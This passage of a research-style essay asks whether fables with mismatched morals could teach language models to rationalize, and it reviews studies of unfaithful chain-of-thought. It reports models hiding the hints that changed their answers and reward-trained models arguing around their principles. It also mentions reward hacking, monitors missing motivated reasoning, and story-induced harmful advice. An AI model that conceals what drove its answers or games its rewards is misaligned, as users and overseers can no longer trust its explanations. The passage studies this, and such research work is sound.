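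The least worrying outcome is that the model moralizes more. Russell and colleagues compared machine stories with human ones and found that models already moralize a lot, and training on more stories with lessons could make the habit spread. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of training data in which 90% of correct answers include an irrelevant date, so the model may start adding dates to answers that don't need them. It could start adding closing lessons in the same way. But this would only explain how often the model states a lesson, not whether the lesson fits the story.

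A model might also absorb a lesson without any good argument for it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents about a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept to such claims even when told that its training had included something false, although it gave up claims that clashed with basic knowledge of the world more easily. Unlike a badly matched fable, those documents gave background and supporting reasons for the claim, so a thousand fables that merely announce "be kind to strangers" might be less persuasive. If the model did absorb the lesson, a developer who only wants a kind model could count that as success.

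Models can do something like rationalizing without training on fables. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models may switch to the hinted answer and justify it without mentioning the hint. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that training a model to prefer certain answers made it argue its way around later instructions that conflicted with that preference. The hint and the trained preference play the same role as the character in the farmer's story.

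### From fables to the model's own answers

Even a model that rationalizes perfectly in fables might explain its arithmetic as faithfully as before. Something has to carry the habit over.

The best evidence that anything carries over from stories to a model's behavior comes from another experiment in *Story Imprinting*. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. The stories contained no AI characters, and the chats covered situations that the stories did not. The effect was strongest for characters who resembled the assistant. If the same is true of morals, a wise adviser who draws the wrong one would be a worse influence than a fable's fox who does the same,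 but it is unclear how much influence an anonymous narrator would have.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It treats a model's response to any prompt as a weighted mixture of what different personas would write. If the fine-tuning examples all come from one persona, training raises that persona's weight on every prompt, including prompts on unrelated topics. It is unclear which persona a set of ill-fitting fables would suggest. It could be someone who distorts facts to suit a conclusion, or someone who writes old-fashioned children's stories.

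There are also reasons to expect a model to learn little from such a lesson. In *Story Imprinting*, simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats, but transfer was much weaker in a model without chat training when they used a mixture closer to general web text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to use documents to keep a model that later learned to cheat from behaving badly in other ways. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, as compatible with good behavior. The documents did not prevent the other bad behavior.

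More importantly, the habits that carried over from stories to chats in these experiments were visible in the text, such as harmful advice or a remark about bees, while unfaithfulness often isn't. To be unfaithful in a chat, the model would have to carry over a two-step procedure, choosing its answer based on one cue and then citing something else, and apply it to a new kind of cue, such as the user's opinion. *Story Imprinting* does show some abstraction. Models trained on stories about people whose body language suggested they liked spreadsheets later chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models trained on stories about people who disliked spreadsheets. But a taste for analytical work is very different from a general way of giving reasons.

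Shuffling the lessons produces only random mismatch, which by the argument above should mainly teach a model to rely less on events. A test for rationalization needs another copy of the model, trained on stories in which the character decides the lesson and the link cites the events, with the same share of unsupported lessons as the shuffled set. The test also needs a copy trained on correctly paired lessons, because training on stories can shift a model's answers by itself. In one set of *Story Imprinting* stories, a character argues for putting either future generations or people alive today first, while another mostly asks questions. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these stories raised its preference for future-focused charities from 16% to 69%, even when neither position belonged to a particular kind of character.

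## Do models already give reasons that did not produce their answers?

Models already give reasons that did not produce their answers, even without fine-tuning on stories with mismatched lessons. How often they do this depends on the model, the question and the method of measurement. If a story-trained model rationalizes, researchers therefore can't attribute this to the stories unless they know how often the model would have rationalized without them.

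The text of an answer doesn't show what caused it, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it, alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or ask a question and its reverse and check whether the two answers are compatible.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model picks option B on a chemistry question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now picks C. If its chain of thought discusses only chemistry, it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

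In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They put biases into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, and their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

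Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the chain of thought in those cases and judged whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

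Five of the hints added text to the question, and together they changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model hardly mattered, but the kind of hint did:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
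|---|---|---|
| It picked this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This option comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods' results differ most on the professor hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds matches a search for the word "professor", but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

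The wording of the hint also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure for the same model, and Young thinks this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

These models write out their reasoning and then a separate reply to the user, so it also matters which text counts as the explanation. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short reply omits most of the reasoning, whether or not it is important. Either way, someone who saw only the reply usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

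A switch to the hinted option isn't always due to the hint. If a model is right the first time and then gets the question wrong for some unrelated reason, it will pick the hinted option about one time in three, because there are three wrong options. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely, and by keeping only questions the model answers correctly without the hint.

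Leaving out the hint isn't conclusive either. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider C first, find a decent argument for it and stop looking. The written argument would have produced the answer, even though it omits what prompted the search. The test also covers only the causes that researchers plant. A model that acknowledged all of them might still leave out whatever decides its answers to ordinary questions.

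When a model agrees with a hint, readers often can't tell from its text whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained classifiers on the internal activity of three small models to tell the two cases apart. Before a model had written any reasoning, a classifier could predict a switch to the hinted option about as well as the commercial model GPT-5 nano could after reading the whole chain of thought.

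### Asking a model why it left out Einstein

Researchers can also plant a reason in the chain of thought. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. In one version, the sentence was an instruction to avoid Einstein because the model hated humans. In a milder version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

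Across 50 such questions, the expected item now appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the version. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing. The models gave the real reason in 1% to 18% of cases after the hateful sentence and in 14% to 71% after the milder one. In the other cases, they gave reasons such as wanting a diversity of fields. The researchers seem to have asked even when the item had stayed on the list, which would somewhat lower the figures for DeepSeek-R1, the model that kept it most often.

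In this experiment the written reasoning produced the answer, but the later explanation did not include it. A story experiment that examined only the chain of thought could miss a change in how the model explains itself afterwards.

### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning to test whether its answer depended on that reasoning. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of all Huhulians have at least four. It multiplied the two figures and picked 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the mistake, got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

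In another version of the test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as it does after all five, the last four made no difference to that answer.

They tried this on a large chatbot model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could answer without it.

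Newer models write far more before answering, but how closely that text tracks their progress towards an answer still depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points. On general-knowledge exam questions, both models could often give their final answer almost from the start, well before a reader could tell from the text what it would be. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 got closer to its final answer at about the same rate as the text revealed that answer. The difference between the two sets of questions was weaker for GPT-OSS.

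Even when reasoning helps a model, much of it may come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, selected problems that three models could solve only by reasoning. Typically, a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. That sentence came after 13–23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning after that sentence often read like careful checking but hardly affected the answer.

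The researchers then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the later numbers. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect of the early numbers, because that version also dropped all the later text, including any checking that might have caught the error. Still, the results suggest that one chain of thought can contain both reasoning that produced the answer and reasoning that came after the model had settled on it.

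Researchers disagree about what it means when a model gives the same answer after its chain of thought is altered. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if altering it changes the answer, and uses necessity to distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalization. Lanham and colleagues were more cautious, because reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful.

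Human readers' judgments support the caution. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used 1,304 chains of thought that people had labelled, 340 of them as unfaithful. About half came with a score for how much the answer changed when researchers removed one step at a time. If that score measured faithfulness, faithful chains would usually score higher than unfaithful ones, but they did so in only 35% of comparisons, which is worse than chance.

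Angdembay and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model which really solved a problem can often solve it again with a step missing, while a rationalization may be the only thing leading to its answer. The labels could be wrong, since readers can misjudge what produced an answer. But the score also pointed the wrong way when the researchers had planted a hint and knew it had changed the answer.

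### Asking a question both ways round

Planted hints and altered reasoning are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also rationalize on plain questions. The study generated 4,834 pairs of questions in which one answer should be yes and the other no, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

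One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. The same reasoning implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked that question, the model wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

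Fifteen models each answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one than on the other. The model also had to lean toward yes or no on questions of that type, and its worse result had to be on the question where that lean gives the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04%, or two pairs. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may reflect ambiguous questions more than rationalization. The rate was 2.09% for a model with chat training and 3.25% for Llama 3.1 70B, a similar model without it, so chat training can't be the only cause of rationalization.

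These rates are much lower than the hint results, but the two measure different things. Young's 30% for unacknowledged hints is a share of the answers that a hint had changed, and is equivalent to about 10% of all answers given with one of the five added hints. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and did not try to mislead the model.

Incompatible answers don't prove rationalization either. A change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, which would show only that its recall is unreliable. In roughly half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts without switching arguments. Unreliable recall can't explain the pairs in which it kept the same facts but switched arguments, which made up 18% of the unfaithful pairs for the typical model. The test also misses rationalization when a model always relies on the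 same bad cue and invents the same false fact to justify it, because its answers to the two questions will be compatible.

The same researchers found another kind of unfaithful reasoning in competition mathematics. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has solutions. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but one failed example can't establish it, just as a story about one careless farmer's lucky spring can't establish that careless people always prosper.

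### Changing the decision and reading the reasons

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the decision instead of the reasoning, using two small models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. A classifier that read a model's internal activity before any reasoning began predicted the decision with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then nudged that activity toward or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction.

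In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without the nudge, the model replies that it can't play songs. With the nudge, it writes that the tool only adjusts volume but that the user may want the song anyway, and concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. Judge models found that the reasoning often justified the reversed decision in this way. Because the nudge continued while the model was writing, it may have directly distorted the reasons as well as changed the decision.

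Sometimes the reasons don't even point toward the conclusion. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports a test in which a second model read Gemma 27B's reasoning, with the final recommendation removed, and predicted whether Gemma had recommended honesty or deception. The second model was right about 97% of the time when Gemma had recommended honesty, but only about 53% of the time when it had recommended deception. A person could test a fable the same way by covering the last line and guessing the lesson.

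### Training that rewards the conclusion

A preference acquired in training can play the same role as the nudge. Howe and Carroll rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct for making certain choices, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. They did this in five settings:

- The reward favored complying with harmful requests, and the principles required the model to avoid harm.
- The reward favored safe options, and the principles favored risky ones.
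- The reward favored risky options, and the principles favored safe ones.
- The reward favored waiting for a larger payoff, and the principles favored a smaller one now.
- The reward favored the immediate payoff, and the principles favored waiting.

The reward depended on the choice and on correct formatting, not directly on the quality of the reasoning. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and wrote more justifications for breaking them. In one example, the principles favored long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not need the money in a year. In another, it wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

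Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these scores, one researcher rated 50 examples from one setting. The researcher's score matched the model's in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. When scores were grouped into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Motivated reasoning also made a small monitoring model more likely to miss violations.

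The main prompt may have encouraged this behavior, because it had the model say what it thought the right response was before working through the principles. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, it followed them more, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, on one rather small model.

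Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A person who badly wants to buy a car may dwell on its good points, ignore the repair bills and sincerely conclude that it is a bargain. An honest record of those thoughts would be faithful, even though the thinking was biased. A model's chain of thought might likewise accurately report biased reasoning. Stories with unsupported lessons could therefore make a model's arguments worse without making its explanations less faithful. To detect this, researchers would have to judge the quality of the arguments as well as their faithfulness.

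Some training methods aim to make a model's reasoning more faithful, but ordinary fine-tuning may make it less so, even when it doesn't reward any particular conclusion. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned three models on questions and answers, mostly without reasoning. They then cut the models' reasoning short, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. After training on commonsense or medical questions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, more often gave the same answer when its reasoning was cut short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little.

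The researchers treat this as a loss of faithfulness, but some of it may be a loss of quality. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned Llama model responds to a patient with a painful eye by repeating, step after step, that the condition is serious and needs immediate attention. Cutting off these repetitions is unlikely to change its diagnosis.

### Why a story experiment needs a control group

The model trained on mismatched stories should be compared with a copy trained on correctly paired stories rather than with the original model, because ordinary fine-tuning may also lower faithfulness. Both copies need the same lessons, since a model might defend a preference it picked up from well-made fables, much as Howe and Carroll's models defended theirs.

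The copies should also be about equally accurate. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the unfaithful explanations in their collection came with wrong answers, so if mismatched fables made a model worse at exams, its explanations might look less faithful for that reason alone.

In the hint test, two copies of a model can acknowledge hints at the same rate but differ in how many they leave unacknowledged. If hints change 100 of one copy's answers and it acknowledges the hint in 70, 30 are left unacknowledged. If hints change 200 of the other copy's answers and it acknowledges the hint in 140, the rate is still 70%, but 60 are left unacknowledged. A researcher should report both how often hints changed the answers and how often the model acknowledged them.

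Detecting a small effect would also take a large experiment. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 changed answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of hints acknowledged. Young's models averaged about 860 each, from 498 questions with five hints. The researcher would probably need more than 1,400, because answers to the same question under different hints tend to be similar. Training several copies on each set of stories would also help, since even copies trained on identical stories can differ by chance.

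## What happens when the reasoning in training data is unrelated to the answer?

Shuffling the morals in a set of fables would give a model thousands of examples in which the conclusion is unrelated to the text before it. Researchers have run a similar experiment with mazes, where a program can check every step of the reasoning.

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A model is given the positions of the start, the goal and all the walls, then writes a route. The route is correct if every step goes to a neighbouring open square and the last one reaches the goal.

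### A search written out step by step

Most of the models wrote a trace, which is a record of a search, before they wrote the route. The traces in the training data came from A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a list of squares that it has found but not yet explored. Each square's score is the number of steps taken to reach it plus the number that would still be needed if there were no walls. A* explores the square with the lowest score, adds its open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

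Suppose the start is in column 2, row 3, and the goal is in column 5, row 7. The square to the right of the start is one step from it and at least six from the goal, so its score is 7. The square to the left is also one step from the start but at least eight from the goal, so its score is 9, and A* explores the right-hand square before the left-hand one. The trace has one line for each square that A* adds to the list and another for each square that it explores. Each line gives the number of steps from the start and the minimum number to the goal.

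Because the rules are exact, the researchers could write a checker that replays a trace line by line. A checker for fables could not be this exact. This one rejects a trace if the search enters a wall, jumps to a square that isn't a neighbour, explores a square that isn't on the list or doesn't have the lowest score, or stops before the goal.

The researchers then made a second training set in which each maze kept its own correct route but got the trace of a different maze, with different walls and usually a different start and goal. A third set contained only mazes and routes. The models were small, with about 380 million parameters, and started from random values, so they had learned nothing before this training.

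On new mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on correct traces found a correct route 79.9% of the time. The model trained on traces swapped between mazes succeeded 83.3% of the time, and the model trained on routes alone succeeded 10.0% of the time. Writing a trace first greatly improved accuracy, and it made little difference whether the training traces matched their mazes.

None of the traces written by the model trained on swapped traces passed the checker. In 59% of its responses, the first error was exploring a square that wasn't on the list, generally because the search began in the wrong place. In another 31%, the first error was entering a wall. The model had learned to write a search of some other maze and then solve the one it had been given.

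The researchers trained a second pair of models on mazes with randomly scattered walls, one with correct traces and the other with swapped traces. They then tested both on an unfamiliar type of maze, cave-like and made by a random walk. The model trained on correct traces solved 62.1% of these mazes, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%. When the researchers repeated the training from different random numbers, the models solved 66.3% and 87.8%. When they shuffled the traces in a different order, the model trained on swapped traces solved 92.5%. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

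In about 8% of its responses, even the first model trained on correct traces wrote a valid search and then a route that didn't match it.

It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help. The same research group speculates in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) that a trace works like extra text added to the prompt, which can make a correct answer more likely even if the text means nothing to a reader. Writing a long trace also gives a model more computation before it gives a route. On the cave-like mazes, a model trained on correct traces may learn to read the route off its own trace, so that a mistake in the trace carries over to the route. Training on swapped traces wouldn't encourage this.

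The main result also holds for school mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) swapped worked solutions between unrelated problems and trained models about the size of GPT-2 on the mismatched pairs. The models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. Even when models were trained on valid solutions, 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid solutions.

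### What plays the part of the maze in a fable?

In a fable, the events correspond to the trace and the lesson to the route, but the maze has no obvious counterpart. A model trained on swapped traces could still work out the route from the maze. If someone shuffles the lessons of fables at random, nothing in the text determines the lesson, so by the loss argument the model can only learn how common each lesson is.

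The maze result therefore provides little evidence about randomly shuffled lessons. It is closer to the case in which the main character determines the lesson. In that case, the character has the same role as the maze, because a model could predict "prudence pays" from the farmer alone. It could still write about the dam and the flood, because fables contain events, without using them to predict the lesson. A prompt that names the moral could have the same role.

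Another difference is that every route in the training data was correct. An unsupported lesson is more like a wrong route, at least if the lesson is supposed to say what the story shows. *Shape of Thought* (2025) tested a closer case by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on chains of thought that all ended in a wrong answer. The models still got better at mathematics and programming, in some cases more than models trained on human-written solutions.

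Those chains came from more capable models, and a chain that reaches a wrong answer can contain many sound steps. The counterpart would be a well-plotted fable with the wrong moral, which might still teach a model a good deal about plots. Style also mattered, since training on the human solutions worked better after a language model paraphrased them to read more like a model's own writing.

### When only some of the traces are wrong

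A real collection of fables probably mixes supported and unsupported lessons. Stechly and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, but lower when they were mixed. Trace validity kept falling as the share of swapped traces grew.

The paper gives scores for models using three mixtures. These models were trained on 50,000 mazes, so their scores are best compared with one another, not with the scores above. The researchers also trained each model further, rewarding correct routes and ignoring the traces.

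| Traces swapped | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid trace | Correct routes after the further training | Correct routes with a valid trace after the further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 81.2% | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 30.3% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Before the further training, accuracy was still falling slightly when 75% of the traces were swapped, so most of the recovery must have come as the last quarter was swapped. Kambhampati and colleagues take the dip as a sign that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than what the traces mean. This seems plausible, because a model can rely on traces that are all correct and ignore traces that are all swapped, but with a mixture it may rely on traces that are sometimes wrong.

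If fables behave the same way, even a small share of unsupported lessons could do harm, because the model would still rely on events while some of the examples taught it not to. It might then choose worse lessons without necessarily reasoning worse, since with a quarter of the traces swapped, 84.9% of the correct routes still followed a valid search. The effect could also be slight if only one moral in seven is unsupported, the estimate used earlier as an example, because that share is well below a quarter.

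An editor also shouldn't expect the recovery at the other end. That recovery depended on the maze, which gave the model another way to find the answer, and the model has no other way to find a random lesson.

The further training also matters, because developers often reward a fine-tuned model for good answers. In the model trained on 75% swapped traces, correct routes rose from 60.0% to 91.2%, but the share of them with a valid trace fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. In the model trained on 25% swapped traces, that share rose. Rewarding good answers may therefore do nothing to repair a model's reasoning when most of its training traces were mismatched.

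### Models that already know something

Unlike the small maze models, the models that developers fine-tune have already been trained on many stories with morals. Stechly and colleagues ran a smaller test with such a model, Qwen3-8B, which is about twenty times larger than their maze models. They wrote the traces in English sentences. The table shows how often it found a correct route after each kind of fine-tuning.

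| Fine-tuning data | Training type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes alone | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The model solved only 1.3% of mazes of the training type before fine-tuning and 98.0% after fine-tuning on swapped traces. The researchers cite this rise as a preliminary sign that their findings extend to pretrained models. But fine-tuning on routes alone did slightly better, so the swapped traces apparently contributed nothing, and they hurt performance on the cave-like mazes. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have already known how to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format. Correct traces helped a lot on the mazes with long corridors, so the content of the reasoning did matter there.

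The surprising part of the original result, that irrelevant reasoning can be better than none, therefore didn't carry over to this model. The model did reproduce the less surprising part, answering correctly 98.0% of the time on the training type of maze without ever writing a valid search before a correct route.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found much the same with questions in ordinary English. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on three sets of questions about short texts. Each trace named a question type and quoted a fact as the basis for the answer. In one version of the training data, the type and fact were correct. In another, a program picked the wrong type and fact, but the answer was still correct.

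One text lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs. The question is which other employer Hasratyan worked for while at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia (1964 to 1975). The Llama model trained on wrong traces wrote that it needed the fact that Hasratyan had worked at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959. It then answered correctly.

This closely resembles a fable that describes a cracked dam and concludes that one should be kind to strangers. Here, though, the conclusion is true, and the text supports it in a different part from the one the model cited.

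Two models were each tested on three sets of questions. They gave more correct answers after wrong traces than after correct ones in three of the six comparisons, and fewer in the other three. On questions about overlapping dates, such as the one about Hasratyan, Qwen scored 63.9% after wrong traces and 52.9% after correct ones. On short puzzles about facts and deductions, Llama scored 86.2% after wrong traces and 94.4% after correct ones. A larger Llama model, also tested on the date questions, scored slightly lower after wrong traces (79.3%) than after correct ones (82.0%).

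Wrong traces may have done so little damage because the models hardly needed traces to answer these questions. Counting the larger model, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of seven comparisons. The scores for the traces are also hard to interpret. On the date questions, the small Llama model was trained to quote wrong facts, yet by the researchers' measure, it found the right fact 73.6% of the time.

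Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the form of a trace but not its meaning. This explanation fits the maze results, though the study doesn't test it directly.

They also asked 100 people to judge different kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. On a five-point scale, people gave the correct traces built by the program an average of 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The long, rambling traces of the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.31. Yet three of the four models tested answered most accurately after training on the rambling traces. How much sense a trace makes to people is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps a model. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, in another experiment by their group, seeing a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

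### Relevant reasons can do harm too

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on even good rationales often hurts a model's performance. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. GPT-4o judged only one rationale in a sample of 360 unhelpful, and a person who checked that one disagreed.

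Adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of mathematics problems. Rationales generally helped on hard tasks and lowered accuracy on easier ones, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

To test whether the extra text itself lowered accuracy, the researchers replaced the rationales in three tasks with meaningless markers, matched to their average length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm in those tasks. In the small maze models, by contrast, meaningless traces had worked far better than none. This may be because finding a route through a maze takes many steps, while these tasks take few.

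The researchers also examined 100 questions that the model got wrong with rationales and right without them. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and just repeated the question in 23. The answer conflicted with the reasoning in only two. In one of the other cases, the model had to choose who wakes up late in a sentence saying that Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because one of them wakes up late. It reasoned that the late riser must be the other person and answered Hunter, which is wrong but follows from its reasoning.

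Bhambri and colleagues' model did the opposite when it cited an air force college in its reasoning but answered with a museum. One possible explanation is that training teaches a model how much to rely on its own reasoning. If the reasons in the training data lead to the answers, the model learns to base its answers on its reasoning, which sometimes leads to mistakes; otherwise, it learns to answer independently of its reasoning. By analogy, fables with supported lessons would teach a model that the last line depends on the events, and badly matched ones would teach it that the last line doesn't.

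This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Zhu and colleagues also picked cases where the rationale had probably misled the model, so conflicts between reasoning and answer would necessarily be rare.

### Ignoring reasons and inventing them

These experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a model that gives good answers after meaningless reasoning, but not that the model has learned to justify its answers.

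A model that rationalizes picks reasons to suit its conclusion, as when it cites the cracked dam for a lesson it chose because of the farmer. The models trained on swapped traces didn't do this, because shuffling the traces removed any connection between reasons and answers. The search they wrote matched no particular maze and didn't support the route that followed. These models were unfaithful in the sense that their written steps weren't the steps that led to the route, but they weren't persuasive, and anyone who checked the search would have noticed the mismatch.

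*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* points out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that its experiments don't measure whether a trace faithfully records how the model got its answer. A model might do part of its work while writing nonsense, and might even need to write the nonsense to do that work.

It is also unknown whether the habit spreads to other kinds of question. Stechly and colleagues' small models have a vocabulary of 944 symbols that covers only mazes, so they can't explain an answer about chemistry or medicine. Bhambri and colleagues' models are ordinary chat models, so a researcher could give them the professor's hint from the previous section and see whether the model trained on wrong traces acknowledges it less often than the one trained on correct traces. The study didn't include this test, and it measured answers and traces only on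 the kinds of question the models had trained on.

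## What happens when the reasoning was written to fit a known answer?

The swapped maze traces were unrelated to the routes that followed them. Developers also train models on reasoning that does lead to the answer, because the model that wrote it knew the answer from the start. Writing reasoning this way is called *answer-visible generation*.

Writing reasoning to fit a known answer is a convenient way to make training data when a developer has thousands of questions with good answers but no record of how anyone reached them. A model reads each question with its answer and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. The developer then trains another model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question alone.

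Someone who writes a fable to fit a fixed lesson works in much the same way. If the lesson has to be "luck can spare the careless", the writer makes the river flood the far side of the valley. The finished story can still support its lesson, and a rationale written with the answer visible can likewise be valid. The concern is that a model trained on such a rationale will have to reason without knowing the answer in advance.

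### A hint that disappears

In *STaR*, an early version of this method, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, write a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

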